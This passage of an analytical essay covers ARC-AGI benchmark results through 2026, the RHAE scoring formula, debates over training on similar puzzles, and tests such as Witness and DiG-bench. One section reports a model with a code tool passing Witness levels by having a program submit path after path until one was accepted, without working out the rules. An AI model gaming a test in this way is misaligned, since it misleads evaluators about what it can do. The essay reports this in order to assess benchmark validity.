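- The network learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.

Training the network from scratch and solving the public evaluation set took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 card. The training data included the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. On ARC-AGI-2 the model solved about 17%, and eight such models together solved about 22%. Faisal mentions another model of almost the same size that reached 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard.

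AlexNot, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, without using a neural network. It randomly changes the promising programs and uses hand-written detectors for things like objects and symmetry to decide what to try first. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, slightly more than the 29.72% that Nguyen and Trinh give for NVARC's released network alone. So AlexNot must have solved at least a few puzzles that the neural network couldn't.

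### Whether a high score needs general intelligence

The main results, in order of date, are these. A dash means that there is no comparable figure for the cost.

| Date | System | Task set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kaggle winner, brute force | Version 1, private | about 20% | – |
| June 2024 | Greenblatt, programs by GPT-4o | Version 1, public | 50% | – |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects, test-time training | Version 1, private | 53.5% | – |
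| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | Version 1, semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | Version 1, semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| May 2025 | o3 | Version 2, semi-private | about 3% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Version 2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Version 2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Land's search system | Version 2, semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
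| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Version 2, semi-private | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| September 2026 | Cognizant's small transformer | Version 1, public | about 76% | – |
| 2026 | AlexNot | Version 2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Version 1, semi-private | 98.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Version 2, semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | Version 2, private | 91.25% | about $0.20 at most |

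A score of about 76% on version 1 doesn't require general intelligence, because Cognizant's transformer reached it and can only fill in coloured grids. Chollet may still have been right that o3, which scored about the same, was adapting to new tasks, since two systems can get the same score in different ways, but the score alone couldn't show that. In October 2026, Reflection's language model Beam 1.0 got 74.0% on version 1 and 23.5% on version 2, while Cognizant's transformer got 76% and 17% on public tasks. These scores don't show which system can also do other tasks, such as writing an email.

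The small systems adapt to rules they haven't seen, which is what ARC set out to test. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a lookup table of old puzzles wouldn't solve new ones. But the systems lack breadth. Their developers studied the format and gave them coordinates, rotations and symmetry detectors, and on Chollet's account much of the intelligence in such a system belongs to the developers. Case and Danger extended their approach to a very different problem, finding the differential equations behind measurements in physics, biology and business, but they had to build a second version of the program to do it.

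Version 2 is harder to dismiss as a test of general ability, because no very small system has come near the large models' scores on it. This is perhaps because a puzzle with several interacting rules requires a long chain of steps that a small network can't keep in order. But it would be risky to conclude that only a general system can solve version 2. Less than two years after o3 scored 75.7% on version 1, a network that someone can train in an afternoon got a similar score. The offline contest also shows that teams can score above 90% on version 2 with systems built for it.

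So the case that GPT-6.2 is a general system has to rest mainly on its other abilities. Its grid scores show that it can also find exact rules from a few examples, which Chollet had expected language models to be bad at. How much of this ability comes from training on similar puzzles is a separate question.

A model that produces the correct grid may still be unable to use the rule in other ways. Beger and colleagues tested this on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to define the rule, classify examples by it, generate new examples, edit grids and apply the rule in reverse. Claude Opus 4.6, at low effort, produced the right grid for 87.6% of the puzzles but passed all five other tests for only 37.6%.

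Part of that drop is expected, because passing all five tests is harder than passing any one of them. The model passed the individual tests between 67% and 91% of the time, and if its failures had been spread at random, it would have passed all five for about 30% of the puzzles. The comparison with Kimi K2.5 is more informative. Kimi got 63.4% of the grids right, far fewer than Claude, but passed all five tests slightly more often, for 38.6% of the puzzles. If the grid score measured how well a model understands a rule, Claude should have been well ahead on those tests too.

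## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game without instructions

Unlike the grid puzzles, the games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no demonstrations of the rules, so a player has to press the keys to find out what they do.

### The first moves of a game

The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. There are at most seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. After each action the game shows a new picture, or a short series of pictures if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes while the player thinks, because the designers wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, and how to format its replies, but not what counts as winning.

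The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that such a game requires. The player has to gather information by acting (exploration), use it to build a model of how the game works (modelling), decide what to aim for (goal-setting), and find and carry out a series of actions that achieves that goal (planning).

All four come up at the start of cd82, a public game with a container, some paint and a target picture in the top-left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that the third key turns the container, and had seen by step 6 that the fifth key dips it in paint. Its exploration had gone well. Next, a player needs to realise that the way the container faces determines where the paint goes, and that the target picture is something to copy. The plan is then to turn the container the right way before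 each dip. Opus never connected these ideas and scored 0%.

In ls20, another public game, the levels build on each other. The player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the levels. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Level 3 adds something that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the object that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time the contact.

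ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the games by hand. The designers could assume that players had core knowledge, including simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, but could not use letters, digits, recognisable things like keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. They also had software play at random and required that it win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening levels are easier, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

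This produced 135 games. The 25 public ones have between six and ten levels each.

### How the score works

ARC Prize scores these games by relative human action efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "Ray"). For each level an agent completes, the score compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who finished that level. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning longer between them doesn't lower a model's score.

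```
level score  =  min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²
                (0 if the agent does not complete the level)

game score   =  (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + ... + n × level n score)
                / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

upper limit  =  (sum of the numbers of the completed levels) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

If the game score is above the upper limit, the agent gets the upper limit. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

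Suppose a game has three levels. An agent matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as they do on level 2, and fails level 3.

| | Human actions / agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Level 3 | – | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 1.5 |

The game score is 1.5 / 6, or 25%. The upper limit is (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%, so it doesn't affect this score. If the agent had completed the first two levels in half the human number of actions, the weighted average would be 66%, but the limit would reduce the score to 50% because the agent completed only half the game by weight.

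An agent that completed all three levels but took twice as many actions as people on each would also score 25%. So you can't tell from an RHAE score alone whether a model fails to understand games or understands them slowly. Because of the squaring, an agent that finished every level of every game with ten times as many actions as people would score only 1%, whereas most tests would give it full marks. In practice, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the model's score, since finishing at that point would earn at most 4% for the level.

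Nor does a score of 100% require human efficiency on every level. By the formula, an agent that did very well on the first two levels of the three-level game could take about 21% more actions than people on the last one and still get full marks. (The technical report is inconsistent about this. Its text says a level can earn at most 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%.)

ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and beating it earned no bonus. By the April 2026 version of the technical report, ARC Prize had changed the baseline to the median player and added a bonus for beating it. On a hypothetical level where the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, an agent that took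 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

ARC Prize's launch announcement reported a score of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% means that some people solved each game, and a typical player would score much less. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from gameplay logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. People who get stuck receive nothing for the levels they miss, and slower players lose more from the squaring than faster ones gain.

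### What the early models got wrong

None of the four frontier models that ARC Prize tested for the launch in March 2026 reached 1%. In the April report, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.4 had scored higher at launch, 0.26%, even though the rules were stricter then, so something besides the scoring must also have changed between the two sets of figures.

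Researchers at Duke University built software around Opus 4.6 for a few of the public games. With it, the model scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software. ARC Prize concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle and that software written with certain games in mind didn't help much with others.

ARC Prize's analysis of May 1, 2026 covered 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning at each step, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning isn't visible in the official test, so the staff used a separate setup that prompted it for fuller explanations.

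Most often, a model correctly noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for, as with Opus and the paint. In cn04, a game about fitting pieces together by their connectors, Opus found that it could rotate a piece and then place it. But then it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row of the picture for progress.

The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout. This fits well with Chollet's picture of a model as a database of programs, because the model retrieved the closest match it had and kept using it even when the game behaved differently.

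Sometimes a model won a level without working out its rules. In ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleports its character. The mistake didn't matter until level 2, which required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it. In ar25, a game about mirror images, Opus by contrast worked out level 1 correctly and discovered at step 227 that the mirror on level 2 could move, but it then started inventing rules about punching holes.

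Opus tended to settle too early on a wrong theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several but didn't commit to it.

Zeng and colleagues have evidence that much of these models' trouble with new games lay in keeping a theory and testing it, rather than in forming a correct one. Their software, Schema, has the model write its theory as a computer program that predicts what each action will do. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, reports any wrong predictions, and stops a plan as soon as the game does something unexpected. The models tested were Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last at two levels of reasoning effort. With the same weights, they scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public games in the basic setup and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema.

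When Opus 4.8 played the mirror game without the check, it made a change to its program that improved predictions on the current level but made them worse on earlier levels. The share of its whole history that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, its final program reproduced 99.6% of the history.

Schema's results come from public games and depend on a procedure that people designed, so they don't show that a model can learn a new game without help. But the procedure contains no solutions to particular games, and it also helped on two other collections of unfamiliar games. So although a score near zero in spring 2026 was good evidence that a model would fail on its own, it was poor evidence that the model lacked the ability to find the rules.

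### From under 1% to 100%

Until September 2026, ARC Prize reported scores only from its common setup, the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward the notes it selects. It then added the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, so the model can use more of its earlier work.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
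|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Best of four at launch | 0.50% | – |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for Fable 5.2 come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from an ARC Prize statement he quotes in a later post. Which model is ahead depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to get 100%, but Fable 5.2 did better on the Standard harness.

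The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored two months earlier, which is a large rise for one company in that time. The 62.7% is Astra's best result from six settings of reasoning effort, and at the low setting it scored 17.5%. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but The Next Web pointed out that those two figures come from different harnesses.

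ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, not maximum effort, so its score of 30.2% may understate what it could do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump and considers targeted training a plausible cause. The interpretation of all the later scores depends heavily on whether companies trained their models on similar games.

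High scores on the grid puzzles did not reliably predict high scores on these games. On ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-5.6 has 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, has 81.7% and 2.6%. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still do very badly when it has to produce the examples by acting. By late November, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models above 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The best model from any other company on the list, xAI's Grok 4.7, had 10%.

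Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the contest for open-source systems in December 2026 with 72.56%. The same group had won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture and then tried as many of those as it could. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier contest used only three hidden games. The 2026 system can run offline, and it did far better than most of the commercial models on ARC Prize's list.

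### How Astra played

On the Standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down for its next turn. Astra made up the algebra-like shorthand that Marcus found so vindicating as it went along. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that the player can lengthen and shorten, one of its plans read:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The note means that Astra planned to extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, shorten the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, and then shorten the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. Another note listed the cell to click for each operation, such as `rotate=(49,18)`. In another game, wa30, Astra kept track of the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced.

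ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It calls Astra's notes compact symbolic world models, though it says the shorthand is not a full programming language.

A precise notation probably helps, though no one has tested this on Astra itself. In the nearest experiment, Zeng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest public games with Schema, first with its theory written as a program and then with it written in ordinary prose. Its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. On one level of cn04, the version with prose kept re-examining how the connectors worked and needed 1,219 actions, against 279 for the version with a program. But Schema can run the program to make predictions, while Astra on the Standard harness had to work out the consequences of its shorthand itself.

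In a separate test with software called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it went further. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route. As new dangers appeared, it added one program for fighting and another for guards on patrol. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. Astra had built for itself some of what Zeng and colleagues built into Schema.

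With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This refuted ARC Prize's prediction that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI.

This result is evidence against the view that language models can learn only from huge numbers of examples, because within a game Astra learned from less experience than the median person. The comparison favours Astra in some ways. People received a bonus for each game they solved, not for saving actions, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort. Astra could also reason at length before every move. But OpenAI says that models are not told how ARC Prize will score them, so if that usual practice applied here, Astra didn't know either.

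Astra cost much more per game than human testers did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the cost to $4,100, or about $75 a game. RHAE doesn't include cost, and cost is falling so quickly that it is unlikely to support a lasting argument about what models can do.

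### How long each version lasted

Each of the three versions of ARC-AGI has lasted a much shorter time than the one before. Here, a version lasts until any system first exceeds the contests' 85% threshold on its hidden tasks, however much computing power the system uses.

| Version | Released | First score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (o3, 87.5%) | About 5 years |
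| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | June 2026 at the latest (Claude Fable 5, 89.2%) | Under 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 25, 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) | Just over 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | March 25, 2026 | None reported; the best is 79% | More than 8 months so far |

The release dates for the later two versions come from ARC Prize's blog. Part of the trend reflects increased attention to the benchmark rather than increased ability. The 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 offered $20,000 in prizes, and the 2026 contests offered $2 million. By then the large companies were also reporting their ARC scores when they released new models.

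But ARC Prize designed each new version around the weaknesses of the models that existed at the time. If those weaknesses reflected something language models can't do in principle, scores on a new version should have stayed low for longer than five months. The rapid rise is evidence against such a limit even if companies did prepare for the test, because preparation works only on something a model is able to learn. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would do on a kind of task that nobody had prepared it for.

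### What ARC Prize says the result leaves open

ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI. It did not call Astra AGI, partly because the games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect) and closed-ended (each has a fixed goal).

Both properties make learning easier. In a deterministic game, a player who sees a key turn the container once knows that it will always do so. An employee who phones a client on Monday and gets a quick reply has learned much less about what will happen on Thursday. A closed-ended game also tells the player when a level is over, so a player who doesn't know the goal will find out on reaching it. Much real work has no such signal. Learning is arguably also easier because the games change only when the player acts and offer only a handful of actions.

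ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to learn within each game, but not to improve from one game to the next. In its analysis of the 160 runs, ARC Prize describes carrying knowledge between levels as continual learning, which is a generous use of the term. Astra had to remember what it found out on level 1 until the end of the game, but its score would be the same if it forgot each game afterwards. Patel's complaint about an editor who never improves concerns months of work, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

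ARC Prize plans another version, which people are calling ARC-AGI-4. In September it said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Neither fits the current scoring method, RHAE, which requires a task with a clear end and a count of the actions people took to reach it. Open-ended innovation has no clear end, and ten members of the public couldn't provide a baseline for improving an AI system in a 90-minute session. The new test would also be hard to reconcile with Chollet's own criterion that tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Most people have never made a significant invention, so a model that failed to make one would not be falling short of ordinary human ability.

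## How new the ARC tasks were to the models that solved them

A model's training can prepare it for a benchmark in several ways. The model may have trained on the exact tasks. It may have learned only the format, so that it treats rows of digits as a coloured grid with a hidden rule. Or it may have trained on thousands of other puzzles of the same kind. Keeping the tasks secret prevents only the first of these, since anyone can look up the format and write similar puzzles.

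### The colour code

While ARC Prize was testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grid puzzles, the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC puzzles, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data.

The remark shows that the model had learned the format, but not that it was trained on any hidden tasks or on imitations. It could have learned the colour code from the 2019 puzzles, which anyone can download.

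Practice on imitations could raise scores much more. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this might work. A model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, almost any hidden puzzle would resemble one from training, and the model would hardly need to adapt to it. Chollet and colleagues regard this as a new form of overfitting, in which a model knows too much about the domain for the test to measure what it should. Such practice works best if the hidden tasks are of the same kinds as the public ones, as they were in the first two versions.

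ARC Prize believes this has happened with both versions, but isn't sure whether any company did it on purpose or how much it helped. Millions of training examples were not enough for NVARC's small network, which scored only 24% on version 2.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected than ARC-AGI-2 because it has more hidden games than public ones, and ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden ones different. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one. ARC Prize also excludes software written specifically for the games from its official results. It would like to exclude models that companies have trained specifically for the games too, but it can't inspect how they were trained.

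When Zeng and colleagues wrote their paper, no model whose training data ended before the release of ARC-AGI-3 had scored above 30% in the basic setup. Higher scores came from models that could have trained on the public games or on imitations. But newer models are also better at most other things, so the dates are only weak evidence that such training raised the scores.

### The argument over Opus 5

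When Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record, ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, had a private collection of puzzle games called Witness that could test this explanation. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

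In one game built around common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said these results were what one would expect if Anthropic had trained the model on data from the genre, but that Witness couldn't identify what data Anthropic had used.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that neither game was conclusive. A game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and a worse result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Since Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, Kamradt wanted to see detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the improvement was.

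Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had also improved on Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this with programming, where models first mastered a few well-known tests, such as HumanEval, and later became good at a much wider range of work. On this view, ARC-AGI-3 gets the most training effort because it is the most prominent target, and the ability later spreads to other tasks.

Kamradt was right that two games are too few, but Opus 5 stated the rules of one before making a move, so it can't have learned them by playing. On that game, at least, it must have recognised the rules from its knowledge of the genre.

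### Eighteen models on private games

In September, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the detail that Kamradt had asked for, with a larger test of 18 models on 17 private games. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. If a submitted path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where it went wrong. Each game has 20 levels, and each model played every game five times, which makes 1,700 levels per model. The main score is RHAE over the first five levels, which introduce the rules.

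| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 22.8 | 203 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 405 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 414 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 262 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 389 |

A single model's scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, partly because the human baseline for Witness came from the developers' own team. The 30.6 for Opus 5 isn't comparable with the 43.4 from July either. Comparisons between models are more useful. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only 1.2 times as much on the first five levels of Witness. Fable 5, which was behind both Opus 5 and Astra on ARC-AGI-3, came first on those levels. So some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 seems specific to games of that kind, or to the way ARC Prize presents them.

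The results look more favourable when measured by levels solved. Opus 5 solved twice as many levels as Opus 4.8. Astra finished all 20 levels in ten of its 85 runs, and Sol never did. However, the later levels mostly test whether a player can plan a path under rules it has already learned, so Astra may have improved more at using rules than at finding them. The Opus comparison may understate the improvement, because Opus 4.8 ran at maximum reasoning effort while Opus 5 could use only 16,000 tokens of reasoning per turn.

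Ning and colleagues normally gave the models a tidy text version of the board, with a legend and a record of recent attempts. For some models they also tried the raw grid of 64 by 64 cells, first with the same help and then in a minimal setup similar to that of ARC-AGI-3:

| What the model received | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 ÷ Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text board, with help | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
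| Raw grid, with help | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Raw grid, minimal setup | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

This partly explains the disagreement between Ning and ARC Prize. The games were the same in all three rows, yet Opus 5 looks like a modest improvement in the first row and a very large one in the last. Much of its advantage came from reading a raw grid and managing with little help, which the usual Witness setup doesn't require. Anthropic could have produced this skill by training on grid games, but the skill evidently carried over to private games with different rules.

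Ning and colleagues also tried genre training, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public games that shared no rules with the private ones. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of rule-finding, one of which used invented ciphers. The same training did not help a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Practice within a genre can therefore help a model with new rules and even with tasks outside the genre, though the effect here was small. The training took about 950 GPU-hours, and a large company could use far more.

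The runs ended in mid-September, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so they can't show whether the November models have closed the gap between the two benchmarks.

### Games made of text

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) moved further from ARC in *DiG-bench*. They wrote 70 new games, most of them private, in which the player sees only a short string of characters. The rules are odd. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, voles run away from beetles. In the basic setup, Opus 5 was the strongest of eight models and won 50 games, while the weakest won one. Together, the eight models won 57 different games.

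A model that wins 50 such games can learn unfamiliar rules, at least when the games are short. Battleday and colleagues speculate that companies now train their models on so many practice environments that games like these fall between ones the models already know. This is Chollet's idea of interpolation. It is hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which games fall between known ones.

Prime Agent, a system that lets a model write and run code, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5. But on the 20 hardest games in *DiG-bench*, it did no better than Opus 5 did in the basic setup.

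### Whether the models could see the puzzles

Language models may have failed some ARC tasks mainly because of the input format rather than weak reasoning. They usually receive the puzzles as rows of digits, and people also find the puzzles much harder in that form than as coloured pictures.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested models that accept images on three collections of visual puzzles similar to ARC. They first had a model describe each picture separately in words, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal what the pictures had in common. Models did significantly better at solving the puzzles when given these descriptions with the pictures than when given the pictures alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions for a weak one, the weak model came close to the strong model's score.

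The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to errors of perception. This figure probably overstates the role of perception, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted as a perception error. The improvement from adding descriptions is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on classifying errors. But neither result applies directly to the official ARC tests, in which models usually receive digits instead of images.

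Wang and colleagues also cite work by Keya Hu and others that treats ARC as a vision problem. Hu's system takes each puzzle as a picture rather than text and uses a standard vision network, with some training on that puzzle, to produce the output picture. Its success suggests that ARC was hard for language models partly because they had to reconstruct a two-dimensional picture from a string.

Opus 4.6 could master one of the ARC-AGI-3 games with software from Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that this software let the model run its own code on the record of the game. Such code can find and compare the objects in a grid for a model that is bad at seeing them, so the result doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle, although ARC Prize concluded that it did.

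Battleday and colleagues tested this more directly by converting five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the new setup also preserved the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and converting a picture into a short string involves deciding which parts of it matter, which is some of the work the player would otherwise have to do. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that Gemini couldn't work out the rules of simple games.

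Poor perception explains the best models' failures less well than it used to. Opus 5 did just as well on Witness with the raw grid as with the text board, but still solved under a quarter of the levels. Kimi K3, by contrast, lost almost two-thirds of its score when it had to read the raw grid.

### Right answers without the intended rule

A model may have abilities that a low score doesn't show, and it can also answer correctly without understanding the task. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got a grid right by sorting the code numbers of the colours.

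A model that can run code can also win a game without working out its rules, by writing a program that submits one path after another until the game accepts one. With Prime Agent, Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the private Witness games, more than twice its score without code. Ning and colleagues examined how it had won. When they disallowed levels on which a program had submitted at least three wrong paths in one go, or had played without the model's involvement, the score fell to 55.3. When they counted only levels on which the model had chosen the winning moves without a program's help, it fell to 4.4.

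That last figure is too harsh, because it also excludes cases in which the model worked out the rule and then reasonably used a program to find a path that obeyed it. The scoring also cancelled every level that came after a disallowed one in the same run. Even so, a score of 68.1 is a poor measure of how many rules the model discovered.

This problem should affect the official ARC-AGI-3 scores much less. ARC Prize doesn't give models a tool for running code, though a company's own service could use one without ARC Prize seeing it. Trying many solutions also uses up actions, and Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, so it can't have solved those levels by trial and error.

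### What "humans solve 100%" means

The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 follows from how ARC Prize selected the games. It included a game only if at least two people had completed every level on their first attempt. If a game failed this test, its developer revised it or ARC Prize left it out.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists human testers' results for the 25 public games. Testers completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated a fairly similar average score of 48% from the same logs, though its score also gives credit for levels completed before a player got stuck.

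| Version | Who took the test | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people, on the private tasks | 97% and 98%, and every task between them |
| ARC-AGI-2 | More than 400 people, two to ten per task | At least two people solved each task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly 500 people, about ten per game | At least two people completed each game |

Two testers are far too few to establish what an average person would score on version 1. The requirement for version 2 would allow a task that two people solved and eight did not. Version 2 tasks are also much more demanding than version 1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average solving time of about 30 seconds for version 1 and 300 seconds for version 2.

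ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-3 on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It didn't choose them for their skill at puzzles or tell them that the test had anything to do with AI. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although people could spend at least 20 minutes on a game. Since they earned a bonus for each game they completed, some probably gave up on a game because another seemed a better use of their time. So the human average, like a model's low score, may understate what the player could have done.

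The baseline for the number of actions is stricter than the average tester's performance because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. If four out of ten people finish, ARC Prize uses the third-best result of the four. Astra therefore had to use fewer actions than someone near the top third of all testers to beat the baseline on such a level.

At the launch, ARC Prize was therefore comparing the combined results of a group of people (100%) with the score of a single AI model (0.26%). A comparison with the average tester would have been fairer, but the gap in March would still have been enormous. By September, Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness was above the testers' estimated average, even though *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones used to estimate that average.

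### What a score supports

A high score on hidden ARC tasks is good evidence that a system can find and apply rules it hasn't seen, within that genre. The evidence is stronger when the score is on ARC-AGI-3 than on the grid puzzles, because the hidden games differ more from the public ones than the hidden puzzles do. Neither score shows how the system would do in a genre nobody had prepared it for, and Astra's small lead over Sol on the first levels of Witness is a reason not to assume that the whole improvement carries over.

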